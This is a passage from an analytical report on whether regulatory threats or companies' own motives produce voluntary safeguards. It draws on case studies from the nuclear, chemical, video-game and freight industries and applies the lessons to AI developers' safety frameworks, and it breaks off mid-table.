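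A threat of regulation can even produce safeguards without motivating the people who build them. Suppose a bill leads a company to hire ten safety researchers, who then build tests out of conviction. Asked why, they would honestly talk about danger and never mention the bill, but the tests would not exist without the bill. Someone assigning credit does need to know how serious the company believed the threat was, and companies leave traces of that belief in their budgets and lobbying.

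### What each reading predicts

| Observation | Company reading | Threat reading | How a common cause or time lag could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that predate any threat | Common | Rare | Companies may foresee a law before anyone drafts a bill. An accident may prompt a safeguard within weeks and a bill only months later. |
| Differences between companies under one threat | Large, and in line with each company's beliefs and customers | Small, unless the law would cost some companies more | A slow company may look unwilling while it is still building. Public alarm may fall mainly on the best-known companies. |
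| Content beyond what the law would require | Common | Rare | The extra content may anticipate a later, stricter law. An accident may alarm customers about risks that the bill ignores. |
| Behaviour after the threat recedes | Safeguards stay | Companies weaken or drop them | Safeguards that are cheap to keep may outlast the threat for years. Fading alarm may weaken both the threat and customers' demands. |
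| Behaviour after the threat returns | No change beyond the existing trend | New or stronger safeguards | Companies may have started the new measures before the threat returned. One accident may bring back the threat and prompt the measures. |
| Private documents that name the law | The law is absent or incidental | The law explains the spending or the timing | Staff may cite a law late, to justify work already under way. A memo written after an accident may name both the accident and the law. |

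An observation helps separate the readings only to the extent that it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose that 80% of safeguards would survive for a year after a threat recedes if the company reading is right, and that 50% would survive if the threat reading is right, because many are easy to keep. A surviving safeguard would multiply the odds in favour of the company reading by 1.6 (80 divided by 50), while an abandoned one would multiply the odds in favour of the threat reading by 2.5 (50 divided by 20). On these invented figures, an abandoned safeguard is more informative than a surviving one.

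The first edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, shows how hard it can be to fill in even one column. Anthropic says there that it designed its commitments in the spirit of METR's framework and of "emerging government policy". It evidently had governments in mind, so the policy does not predate the threat. But the document was public, and Anthropic hoped it would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers", so the reference to their work could easily have been a courtesy. The same words in a private budget request would be stronger evidence that the threat influenced the policy.

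The content of the policy partly supports both readings. Anthropic said that the measures for its existing models overlapped significantly with its White House commitments. For more dangerous future models, it promised not to deploy any that showed meaningful catastrophic misuse risk when expert red-teamers attacked them, and it contrasted this with merely promising to run such tests. This part of the policy favours the company reading because it went beyond the White House promise on testing. But the promise covered models that did not yet exist, so making it required little of the company at the time, which weakens the evidence. METR also hoped that voluntary policies would serve as a testbed for later regulation, so a company might write demanding terms with a future law in mind.

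A company's label for its policy is even less useful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still described itself as "our voluntary framework" in July 2026, six months after California began requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. A company can use "voluntary" for the parts of a policy that go beyond the law, even if it wrote those parts with the next law in mind.

If one developer tests thoroughly and another barely tests under the same threat of regulation, something about the companies must matter. But we would see the same difference if the threat and a company's willingness were both necessary, because the threat would then move only companies already inclined to act. The comparison therefore shows that willingness made a difference, but not that the willing company would have tested without the threat.

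A threat of regulation that recedes and then returns is a better test than a single change in the threat. Steady improvement in testing methods could explain safeguards that strengthen as the threat grows. It could not explain safeguards that also weaken when the threat recedes and strengthen again when it returns, though public alarm still could.

The most useful changes therefore have little to do with AI. If a government that favours regulation loses an election over food prices, the threat of regulation falls while the public stays about as worried about AI as before. Companies that then cut their safeguards are probably responding to the threat, unless something else, such as competition, changed at the same time.

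## Case studies from other industries

Political scientists have tested whether the threat of regulation leads industries to adopt voluntary agreements by asking the people who negotiated them why they did so. Héritier and Eckert (working paper 2007, journal article 2008) conducted 46 interviews and compared six cases of environmental self-regulation in the PVC and paper industries, at the EU level, in Germany and in Britain.

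### Promises about plastic and paper

Héritier and Eckert expected an industry to start regulating itself when a government took the first steps towards passing a new law or tightening an old one. An agreement reached with no law in prospect would have counted against this. They found that the threat of legislation did make the companies they studied willing to act.

Héritier and Eckert also expected self-regulation to work better when public authorities had more rigorous ways of controlling it, so good performance under weak control would have counted against their hypothesis. The results on this point were less clear. Once the agreements had headed off legislation, the authorities exercised only weak control over how companies carried them out. Yet the two industries performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to market incentives.

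The economics of the two materials suggests how this could work. Mills buy used paper as a raw material, so they have a reason to recycle it even if officials lose interest. Old PVC pipes and window frames are expensive to collect and sort, and the recycled plastic has to compete with new plastic. A PVC manufacturer therefore has less reason to keep a recycling promise once the threat of regulation has gone.

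The threat of regulation may therefore deserve the credit for a promise, while the market deserves much of the credit for what companies then do about it. If red-teaming, which the White House signatories agreed to do, improves an AI company's products, the company has a commercial reason to do it, as with recycling paper. Holding back a profitable model because it is dangerous is more like recycling PVC, since the company gives up profit by doing it.

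Public concern about waste could be a common cause in all six cases. Interviewees could remember whether a law was expected when their company decided to act, but they were much less able to know how the company would have responded to the same concern if no law had been expected.

### A threat that broke up an agreement

*Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes a credible threat of legislation that had the opposite effect. Meyer interviewed 18 people about an attempt to design a standard freight container for Europe. The international shipping container wastes space when it carries the pallets used in European factories and warehouses, so road, rail and water carriers had developed their own containers, most of them incompatible. Companies that specialised in moving freight between rail and road had an interest in a common design. They worked on one in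 a committee of the European standards body CEN, which reached a preliminary agreement in May 1997. The new container could hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 for the comparable international one.

In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognise the design as an official European standard. Companies could still use other containers, but the Commission hinted at further legislation to promote the new one and refused to give details. Rumours spread of tax incentives, and of a ban on other containers after a transition period. Companies believed the threat, partly because the Commission's transport department had a reputation for imposing laws on industry.

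The agreement then collapsed. Carriers that had stayed away from the committee joined it to contest a standard that might become compulsory, and CEN never called a vote. Barge operators complained that many barges would fit only three of the wider containers side by side instead of four. Deep-sea shipping companies persuaded the European Parliament to narrow the container to fit their ships, which meant it could no longer carry pallets. The Council, which represents the member states, took the proposal off its agenda, and the Commission withdrew it in March 2008. As Meyer (2012) stresses in the journal version of the study, the episode ended with looser rules than before, because the Commission decided to permit a longer container that exceeded the old size limits.

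Meyer argues that companies can agree on common rules only when a small group with compatible preferences settles them. Other companies normally stay out because taking part is expensive or they doubt it will achieve anything. A threat of legislation makes the outcome matter more to them, so they join, and each newcomer can hold up an agreement. The threat also moves part of the decision to parliaments and ministries, where opponents have more chances to block an agreement and need less technical expertise to do so.

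He also questions the assumption that companies always want to avoid a law. The rail and road specialists may have welcomed one, since it would have favoured their design over everyone else's.

Meyer concludes that a threat is neither sufficient nor necessary for self-regulation. The collapse is good evidence that a threat isn't sufficient. The evidence that it isn't necessary is weaker, because the 1997 agreement was only preliminary and the industry had still not adopted a standard six years later. The companies were also under some official pressure in 1997. The Commission had worried about container standards for years, and in the month of the agreement it issued a policy paper on combining different modes of transport.

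The Commission's threat was also unusual because it favoured a design that some carriers wanted and others found costly to use. When a government tells an industry to solve a problem by any method, the companies share an interest in finding one. A bill that would make one AI developer's safety framework compulsory for its rivals could divide the industry much as the container did. But Meyer's mechanism applies to joint agreements, and a developer can publish a framework without asking its rivals.

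### The nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania suffered the US nuclear industry's worst accident. That year the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and improve staff training. They had started setting it up before John Kemeny's presidential commission reported on the accident, though some accounts present INPO as a response to that report.

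William Lee, chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), told the regulator that many in the industry came to see the need for such a body in April and May 1979, according to the transcript in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). A meeting note from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979), written before 6 September, already records plans for a staff of about 200. Kemeny did not discuss his report with senators until the 31 October hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Report of the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident* (1979).

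In December President Carter called on the industry to set safety standards and monitor compliance. He also urged a commitment to safety beyond complying with regulation, and Lee said those words could have come from the first description of INPO. The utilities already had such a plan by then, so anyone who started the history in December would wrongly credit Carter with it.

The utilities may still have made the plan because they feared what the government would do. In *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, a speech given when the Kemeny report came out, Selby, the head of a Michigan utility, recalls that the "nuclear option was on trial, probably for its life". The president's commission and the regulator were both investigating, and Selby expected Congress to continue its own inquiry. The regulator's staff had made a first set of recommendations by 2 August, when an industry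 committee sent in comments. Selby also complained of a tendency to require changes to all roughly two dozen factors behind the accident, which he thought might be unproductive. He evidently had new regulation in mind when he described what the industry was doing for itself.

There is also evidence that the companies deserve credit. Lee admitted that the industry had equated safety with compliance and had learned that this was wrong. INPO planned to judge plants against the best performance in the industry rather than a minimum standard, which was more than a utility would need to do to satisfy a rule. By March 1980, 54 of about 64 eligible utilities had paid their share of INPO's $11 million budget, and none had refused. But Lee was describing all this to the regulator, so he had good reason to make the industry look responsible.

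The accident is a very strong candidate for a common cause. It led to the investigations, and the utilities learned from it how much an accident could harm them. In the slides *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, lists the loss of public trust among the accident's effects and counts 100 new plants cancelled afterwards. Lee spoke of the utilities' interdependence, since their ability to keep supplying nuclear power depended on one another's safety. That gave each a reason to care how the others ran their reactors, even if no new rule was coming.

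Insurance was another incentive for utilities to take part in INPO. The industry was setting up an insurer to pay for replacement power after an accident. After six months, it would pay $2 million a week for a year and then $1 million a week for a second year, or about $156 million in total. The premium was estimated at $1.7 million a year for each reactor. Lee and his colleagues expected that utilities would eventually have to take part in INPO to keep this cover. Selby thought this would be enough to make a voluntary scheme work across the industry.

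The threat of regulation and the plan for INPO both appeared within weeks of the accident, and either could have followed from the accident without the other. We therefore cannot tell from the order of events how much the threat contributed to INPO's creation. Because of the insurance requirement, it is easier to credit the industry with keeping utilities in INPO than with deciding to create it.

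### The senators and the video-game makers

The history of video-game ratings is more informative, because one important company changed its position between two dates. Sega, one of the two leading console makers, began rating its games in June 1993, several months before the Senate took up the subject. *Prologue and Part 1* (Harris, 2019), an oral history commissioned by the industry's ratings board, gives the background. In it, Arthur Pober, who ran an advertising watchdog for children's products, recalls warning Sega and its rival Nintendo every few months that the government was looking at their industry. He told them to create a rating system if they wanted to avoid censorship. Sega's president, Tom Kalinske, eventually agreed, and Pober ran Sega's rating council. Gail Markels, then a lobbyist for the film industry, remembers an "explosion" of bills to regulate game content.

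Sega therefore introduced its ratings before the senators threatened regulation, but probably after it already perceived a threat. Sega also had a commercial motive. Kalinske says that 40% of its players were over 18, and a label for adults let Sega sell them violent games while claiming to be responsible.

Nintendo refused to join any group that Sega had created. It preferred to censor, and had the blood removed from its version of the fighting game *Mortal Kombat*. Kalinske thinks Sega's version, which kept the blood, outsold Nintendo's by about five to one. The stricter safeguard lost Nintendo sales, so customer demand is a poor explanation for what followed.

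On 17 November 1993, Senator Joseph Lieberman told colleagues that he planned a bill and a hearing on violent video games. Tom Kalinske, president of Sega of America, wrote to Nintendo proposing a common rating system, without success. On 9 December, just before the hearing began, Sega, Nintendo and a software trade association announced that they had agreed in principle to create a common rating system. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that a coalition of more than 100 companies had acted to head off a compulsory federal system. At the hearing, Senator Herb Kohl said, "If you don't do something about it, we will" (Education Week, 1993).

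In February 1994 Lieberman introduced a bill to create a five-member rating commission appointed by the president. According to *The Ratings Game, Part 3*, a history of the dispute, the bill's supporters said they would drop it if the industry dealt with the problem itself. In March an industry representative asked them to wait until the end of the year and promised ratings on all new games released after 31 October. Game companies founded a new trade association in April, and its first task was to create the Entertainment Software Rating Board.

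Public outcry could again have caused both the threat of regulation and the industry's response. California's attorney general had attacked violent games in October and November, and a week after the hearing the retailer Toys "R" Us stopped selling *Night Trap*, one of the games behind the controversy. But Nintendo was still refusing to cooperate after weeks of outcry, and gave way on the day it had to face the senators. This timing favours the view that the threat of regulation led to the common rating system, if not to Sega's earlier one. It is not decisive, because the hearing was televised and Nintendo may have feared bad publicity more than a law.

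Some companies doubted the threat. At a meeting in January 1994, several participants wanted to defy the senators because a law on game content might well have been unconstitutional. Computer game publishers faced the same senators as the console makers, but they rejected the new ratings board and planned a weaker scheme in which publishers rated their own games by questionnaire. Nobody could stop a publisher from selling an unrated game for a personal computer, whereas console makers licensed every game for their machines and could refuse any without a rating. The threat was therefore more effective where a few companies could enforce a common rule, and AI developers mostly lack that power over one another.

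Later statements about who deserves credit are not much help. Supermarket News' *Rating System Gets 2 Senators' Votes* reported at the time that Lieberman and Kohl had proposed legislation and held hearings to force the industry to act. Two decades later, Lieberman had a better claim than almost anyone to say that the threat had worked, but he praised the industry instead. GameSpot's *ESRB Turns 20, Former US Senator Praises the Group* quotes him saying that the ratings reaffirm the belief that industry self-regulation "can be highly effective".

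### How often threats fail

Interviews and documents can show how a threat worked in a particular case. Without them, we would not know that Nintendo had turned down Sega's proposal shortly before it accepted a common system, or that barge operators joined the argument over containers only when a standard might become compulsory. But memories change. Meyer did his interviews in 2009, after the proposal had failed, and Harris published his oral history 25 years after the ratings board began.

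The larger difficulty is how researchers choose their cases. Héritier and Eckert studied industries in which a voluntary agreement had emerged, so they had little chance of finding a threat that companies ignored. Suppose governments threaten 80 of 100 industries with a law and leave the other 20 alone, and a quarter of each group reaches a voluntary agreement. Then 20 agreements follow a threat and 5 don't. A researcher who studied only the agreements would find that a threat preceded 80% of them, even though the threats made no difference.

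Interviews provide some protection against this mistake because they can show whether a company took the threat into account, but they cannot show how many other companies heard a similar threat and did nothing. Héritier and Eckert's six cases are also probably not independent, since German and British companies can belong to the industry associations that negotiate at European level.

Research on AI has the same problem when it borrows from other industries. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons for AI companies from aviation and nuclear power, which they describe as industries where consortia have been key to improving safety. Such cases can help show how a good consortium works, but because they are success stories, they are a poor basis for estimating how likely AI companies are to build one, with or without the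 threat of regulation.

Meyer's container case shows that a credible threat can fail, but one failure and six successes are not enough to estimate how often this happens. For that, a researcher would need a list of threats that includes the ones that led to nothing, along with similar industries that nobody threatened. Such a list is hard to compile because an industry that ignores a threat signs no agreement and leaves few people to interview. Statistical studies of programmes such as Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety scheme, avoid part of the problem by comparing companies that joined with companies that did not.

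## Statistical studies of environmental and chemical-industry programmes

To compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with companies that didn't, researchers need the same figures for both. For toxic chemicals in the United States, those figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each year industrial plants must report their estimated releases of some 320 chemicals, whether or not their companies have joined a voluntary programme, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the results.

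*Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, points out that a company's reported waste can fall simply because it made less of its product or changed how it estimates waste.

The law also requires the register, and publishing the figures may have led to some "voluntary" cuts. According to GAO's *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program* (1991), publication prompted some companies to set goals for reducing their emissions. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes how companies featured prominently in an advertisement about polluters immediately went to EPA with pledges to improve. A government can therefore deserve some credit for such pledges even if nobody expects another law.

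### The 33/50 programme

EPA launched its first voluntary programme, 33/50, in 1991. It asked companies to cut their combined releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. EPA wrote to 509 of the largest emitters in March and to 4,534 other companies in July. About 1,300 of the 10,167 eligible companies eventually joined, and they accounted for 62% of the 1988 releases. Companies that joined faced no penalty for missing their targets.

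Releases halved by 1994, a year early. In its final report on the programme, EPA (1999) gives most of the credit to the participants. Its figures, in millions of pounds, include waste that companies sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal:

| | 1988 | 1990 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 935 | 743 | 338 | 303 |
| Non-participants | 562 | 522 | 335 | 298 |

Participants cut their releases by 64% between 1988 and 1995, compared with 40% for non-participants. But GAO calculated that about 40% of the reductions between 1988 and 1992 came before the programme began in February 1991, and that non-participants reported about 26% of the 1988–1992 reductions. EPA's figures imply that 28% of the fall between 1988 and 1995 had happened by the end of 1990, and 58% by the end of 1991. It is hard to tell how much of the large drop in 1991 the programme caused, because most companies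 received their invitations partway through that year.

Using 1988 as the base year let companies count cuts they had already made. Companies that set a measurable target against 1988 promised to cut 370 million pounds in total. They had already cut 164 million pounds, or 44% of that total, by the end of 1990, before EPA sent the first invitation.

The Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty, also helped the programme meet its goal. Governments had agreed under the treaty to phase out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. These two made up 14% of releases in 1988 but accounted for 22% of the fall in releases by 1995.

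### Selection bias

The participants' larger cuts do not show that joining made a difference, because companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their releases (selection bias). *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) found such differences in a sample of 325 manufacturers. Participants had about 34,000 employees on average, against 5,000 for the others, and government inspectors had visited participants' plants five times as often in 1989 and 1990. Companies like these might have cut their releases faster even without EPA's invitation.

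One simple remedy is to compare each group with its own earlier record. On EPA's figures, participants' releases fell by about 11% a year from 1988 to 1990 and about 15% a year from 1990 to 1995, while non-participants' releases fell by about 4% a year and then about 9%. Reductions sped up in both groups, and slightly more among non-participants, so this comparison shows no benefit from the programme. But it assumes that the pace would have changed equally in both groups without the programme. Participants may have made their cheapest cuts early, and their reductions might then have slowed if they hadn't joined.

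Researchers can also use statistical controls for size, industry and other differences, but only for those they have measured. A company might join because its new chief executive cares about pollution, which appears in no database. Innes and Sam deal with such hidden differences by a common method:

1. They estimate each company's chance of joining from its size, releases, inspections and other records.
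2. They compare that chance with what the company did. A company that joined against the odds probably had some reason that is missing from the data.
3. They turn this surprise into a number and include it, along with joining itself, in the equation that explains releases.

The number for a company that joined is φ(z)/Φ(z), where z is the company's predicted inclination to join, Φ(z) is its predicted chance of joining, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. This is about 0.2 for a company that joined with a predicted chance of 90%, and about 1.75 for one with a predicted chance of 10%. Companies that stayed out get a negative number, which is further below zero the more likely they had seemed to join.

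The correction mattered in Innes and Sam's study because companies that were more inclined to join than their records suggested also tended to release more pollution. Without it, the comparison would probably have understated the programme's effect. But the method assumes that the hidden influences follow a bell curve, and nobody can check this directly.

### Did the threat of regulation drive joining?

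*EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) studied chemical companies and concluded that they had strong incentives to join the program, because they wanted public recognition and might avoid some of the costs of liability and of complying with mandatory regulation.

Innes and Sam tested more motives and found that a company that had faced enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to join than an otherwise similar company. Companies with more inspections were also more likely to join. EPA insisted that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement, but Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 it had reduced inspections of a company's plants by 26% to 37%, depending on the model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%. They found no sign that companies joined to attract customers who would pay more for greener products.

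This is good evidence that companies wanted an easier relationship with regulators. But the inspectors were enforcing the existing Clean Air Act, so the evidence points to the shadow of hierarchy and not necessarily to fear of a new law.

Innes and Sam gauged the threat of new rules by membership of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, in the states where each company had plants. Larger groups can lobby more successfully for tighter rules. After adjusting for other differences, Innes and Sam found that companies in states with more members were more likely to join. This link was weaker for companies with larger releases, although the biggest polluters would seem to have the most to fear from a new rule. Without the adjustments, participants came from states with slightly fewer members than non-participants did.

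Research on individual plants is no clearer. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) reviews three earlier studies. All three tested whether federal standards for hazardous air pollutants gave plants a reason to join, but only one found that plants releasing relatively more of those pollutants were more likely to join. Two found that plants were more likely to join if regulators had inspected them more often or penalised them under the Clean Air Act. One found that plants in states with more Sierra Club members were less likely to join, the opposite of Innes and Sam's result for companies.

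Under another EPA scheme from these years, the Early Reductions Program, a company that cut its air emissions before EPA proposed a standard would get six extra years to meet that standard. GAO's other *Toxic Substances* report (1994) records that EPA was processing only 40 applications in September 1994. Industry representatives blamed the cost and complexity of the requirements, and said participants got too little time to comply. The low take-up suggests that even a fairly certain law may prompt little early action if acting early is expensive.

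None of these studies of joining accounts for companies that respond to the threat of an industry-wide law without joining a programme. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in whose model companies act early to keep the public out of politics, therefore compared US states instead of participants and non-participants. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat, and found that a stronger threat led companies to reduce toxic releases.

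Innes and Sam found something similar for individual companies. A company facing 1% higher Sierra Club membership released about 0.3% less, whether or not it had joined 33/50, although the result was only weakly significant. They also estimated that companies polluted less in states with strict liability, under which a polluter pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. That result was not statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself over time. Strict liability had no clear effect on joining, so a threat may change how companies behave without making them more likely to join a voluntary programme.

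However, membership of an environmental group is a doubtful measure of the threat of regulation. Places with many members also have more neighbours who complain and more employees who care about pollution. A company might reduce its releases to satisfy them even if the state legislature would never act. These comparisons therefore cannot separate the effect of the threat from that of public concern, which could cause both the threat and the cuts.

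### Did joining change what companies did?

After correcting for selection, Khanna and Damon concluded that joining 33/50 led to a statistically significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. Innes and Sam report that estimate as just under 19%. Khanna and Damon also found that joining lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. The lower current return means that participants probably spent money as well as signing a letter.

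Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied a sample of manufacturers in 19 industry groups and reached the opposite conclusion. They agreed that the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters, but attributed the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 to a trend independent of the programme.

The studies disagree partly because they treat that trend differently. Releases fell at both participants and non-participants in the early 1990s, and companies joined just as the fall was speeding up. A researcher who does not control for the year can therefore attribute to joining part of a decline that both groups shared. Innes and Sam write that Khanna and Damon did not control for the year, and that the effect of joining disappeared when Vidovic and Khanna did.

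But Innes and Sam also controlled for the year and found a much larger effect than Khanna and Damon did. They estimate that joining the programme reduced participants' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level. Between 70% and 85% of this reduction came in 1992, the first full year of the programme.

That estimate is surprisingly high. In the study's sample, participants' releases fell by about 50% on average between 1991 and 1995, and non-participants' by about 34%. If joining explains a cut of 45%, participants would have cut their releases very little without the programme, while companies outside it cut theirs by a third.

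Innes and Sam's measure of releases may be part of the explanation. They used toxicity-weighted pounds, and their adjustment for each year subtracts the same number of pounds from every company. The average participant released about 0.90 million weighted pounds in 1990, and the average non-participant about 0.12 million. If both had cut their releases by 34% for reasons unrelated to the programme, the participant would have cut about 0.27 million pounds more. That difference, about 30% of the participant's releases, could appear as an effect of joining even if joining had done nothing. Innes and Sam's controls for company size may remove some of this error, but probably not all of it.

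The results also depend on whether researchers study companies or plants. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had joined the programme. Some of the plants had also made their own commitments, but these plants did not cut their releases of the 17 chemicals more than the others did. Vidovic and Khanna take this as evidence that voluntary programmes are unlikely to work without rewards or penalties. But a company that promised EPA a cut could have made it at any of its plants, so the comparison tests whether a plant's own commitment mattered and could miss an effect of the company's promise on all its plants.

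A later plant-level analysis, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), found that participants' releases fell significantly faster than non-participants'. The difference was smaller when the researchers identified participants by company instead of by plant.

Reviews that cover several programmes are discouraging. Darnall and Sides combined nine studies from 1999 to 2007 and found participants' performance disappointing, according to EPOnline's *Study* (2008). Darnall partly blamed weak goals, since some companies outside a programme may set themselves harder ones. A review in Resources (2007) of 33/50 and several other programmes found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvement.

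On balance, the evidence suggests that joining 33/50 had little or no effect. A firmer conclusion is difficult because EPA wrote to thousands of companies within a few months. If it had randomly chosen which companies to invite first, researchers could have compared those companies with the rest and avoided most of these problems.

### Responsible Care

US chemical companies started their own programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. Their trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, wrote codes of environmental and safety practice and required its members to follow them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes the programme as a response to the industry's poor public image. In the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, Basta reports that some observers believe the industry acted after Bhopal to "head off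 an avalanche of regulation".

Bhopal, like Three Mile Island, may well have prompted both the industry's code and the threat of regulation. Nash, who studied such codes across several industries, found that trade associations imposed them only where the public and government thought an industry lacked self-control, could not be trusted or was inherently unsafe. Governments are likely to threaten laws in those same industries, so the threat and the public's distrust usually occur together.

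King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members of Responsible Care with other companies and found that members improved more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), used data from 1988 to 2001 and a different method to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants in their sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase amounts to roughly four years of lost progress.

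It is unclear why a safety programme would make pollution worse. Members may have benefited from the programme's reputation without following its codes, since the association had no explicit sanctions for ignoring them. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without such sanctions, because opportunism can overcome even the pressure to conform within a powerful association. Companies with the most to hide may also find membership especially attractive. Researchers try to correct for this, but an incomplete correction would make the programme look worse than it was.

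The results are strong evidence that membership did not produce cleaner plants in this period. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the threat of regulation, because fear of new laws after Bhopal could have led every chemical company to clean up, members and non-members alike. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the chemical industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

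In the same article, an industry representative replied that the association had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later claimed some credit for the improvements, citing a federal report in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* as saying that his research with Lenox had directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also argues that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. If he is right, companies can start a programme by themselves but may need the threat to make it work.

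The rules for joining may also matter, because they can discourage free-riding. In *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, Brau and Carraro (2009) model agreements that take effect only if enough companies sign. They show that this rule can persuade every company to sign when signatories benefit more than outsiders from avoiding a law. EPA's 33/50 programme had no such rule, and 87% of eligible companies did not join.

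### Did the changes last?

Release data provide mixed evidence that EPA's 33/50 programme had a lasting effect. The programme ended in 1995, and in 1996 releases of its 17 chemicals fell by another 11%, while releases of the other chemicals on the register hardly changed. However, participants cut their releases by 10% that year and non-participants by 11%, so the decline was no longer specific to the companies that had made promises.

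*How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* follows about 12,000 plants until 2013. During the programme, participants were quicker than other plants to adopt both methods that prevent waste, such as changing a production process, and methods that deal with it afterwards. After 1995, they kept this lead only in methods that deal with waste afterwards, and they shifted from recycling and recovery towards treatment. Participants therefore made some lasting changes, but not in prevention, which EPA had designed the programme to encourage.

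Of the 779 companies with measurable pledges, 186 failed to meet them. Those 186 had cut their releases by 15% between 1988 and 1990, but their releases rose by 1% between 1990 and 1995. They may have signed because they expected the earlier decline to continue by itself.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out which ones kept their promises to regulate themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through.

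The plants that kept their promises most reliably were also under heavy surveillance, so the finding about explicit threats gives the company reading less support than it might seem to. An explicit threat may attract promises from companies that want only to satisfy the official who made it. Regulators also choose whom to threaten, and they may choose the companies they trust least. Short and Toffel's results therefore do not show that a threat makes a given company less sincere, but they give good reason to expect little from a promise made under threat if nobody checks it afterwards.

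### What could carry over to AI

Researchers could not repeat these studies on AI developers. Innes and Sam's fullest model of which companies joined has about 30 explanatory variables, almost twice the number of companies that signed the White House commitments. Most of the leading American developers signed, so the companies left for comparison would mostly be small or foreign. Developers that did not sign would also have faced the same Congress as those that did.

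AI safety has no equivalent of an emissions register, so researchers who score AI companies on their commitments have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. Vidovic and Khanna cite research showing that companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas reductions were strategically biased, and they preferred the Toxics Release Inventory because reporting to it was compulsory. California now requires large AI developers to report incidents, but a count of incidents would be a poor measure of how carefully a company tests its models.

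These effect sizes should not be applied to AI. A 19% cut or a 16% increase has no clear meaning for a safety framework, and the chemical companies worked with technologies that changed far more slowly than AI.

The problem of the 1988 base year also applies to AI commitments. If an AI company promised in July 2023 to run tests it had begun in January, a count of kept promises would credit the agreement with work already under way. Researchers should therefore measure each promise against what the company was doing before the talks began.

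The findings about inspections suggest that companies in the 33/50 studies cared more about regulators who were already visiting their plants than about laws that might pass. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalents are the Federal Trade Commission and the European officials who enforce the AI Act. A developer that publishes a safeguard when no new bill is expected may still be hoping for gentler treatment from these regulators.

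Responsible Care is probably the closest precedent for a joint promise by AI companies, because competitors wrote their own rules after public alarm and set no explicit sanctions. But AI companies are far fewer and more visible than chemical manufacturers, so it is harder for one of them to ignore a promise unnoticed. With so few companies, following each one as the threat of regulation rises and falls is likely to be more informative than comparing signatories with non-signatories.

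## Experiments on whether voluntary action weakens demand for law

A company that publishes a safety framework to forestall a law is betting that the framework will reduce demand for the law. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, this works because the regulator gains less from a law once the company has acted. But real voters and officials might not notice the framework, or they might take it as an admission that AI is dangerous. If voluntary measures never reduced the pressure for laws, a well-informed company would have no reason to use them to forestall one. The threat reading would then have to rely on other motives, such as preparing early for a law or influencing its content.

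Researchers can test how voluntary action affects public support for regulation by choosing at random who hears about a voluntary measure. In the historical record, public alarm could explain both the safeguards and the threat of regulation. With random assignment, alarm should be about equally common among those who hear about the measure and those who don't.

### Six environmental laws

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz 2018), where "preempt" means forestall, reports experiments on three groups that demand environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. Some of the activists came through the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. In October 2013 it emailed a random sample of its members, donors and subscribers to its political alerts, and 2,374 of them completed the survey. Others had signed an online petition asking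 Congress to act on climate change. The researchers emailed 10,710 signatories, and 16% responded.

Respondents read an argument for and an argument against a law, and said whether the government should adopt it. They then considered the same law again, supposing that every company in the industry had taken a voluntary step, and once more supposing that only half had. The step was either modest or demanding:

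| Issue | Proposed law | Modest step | Demanding step |
|---|---|---|---|
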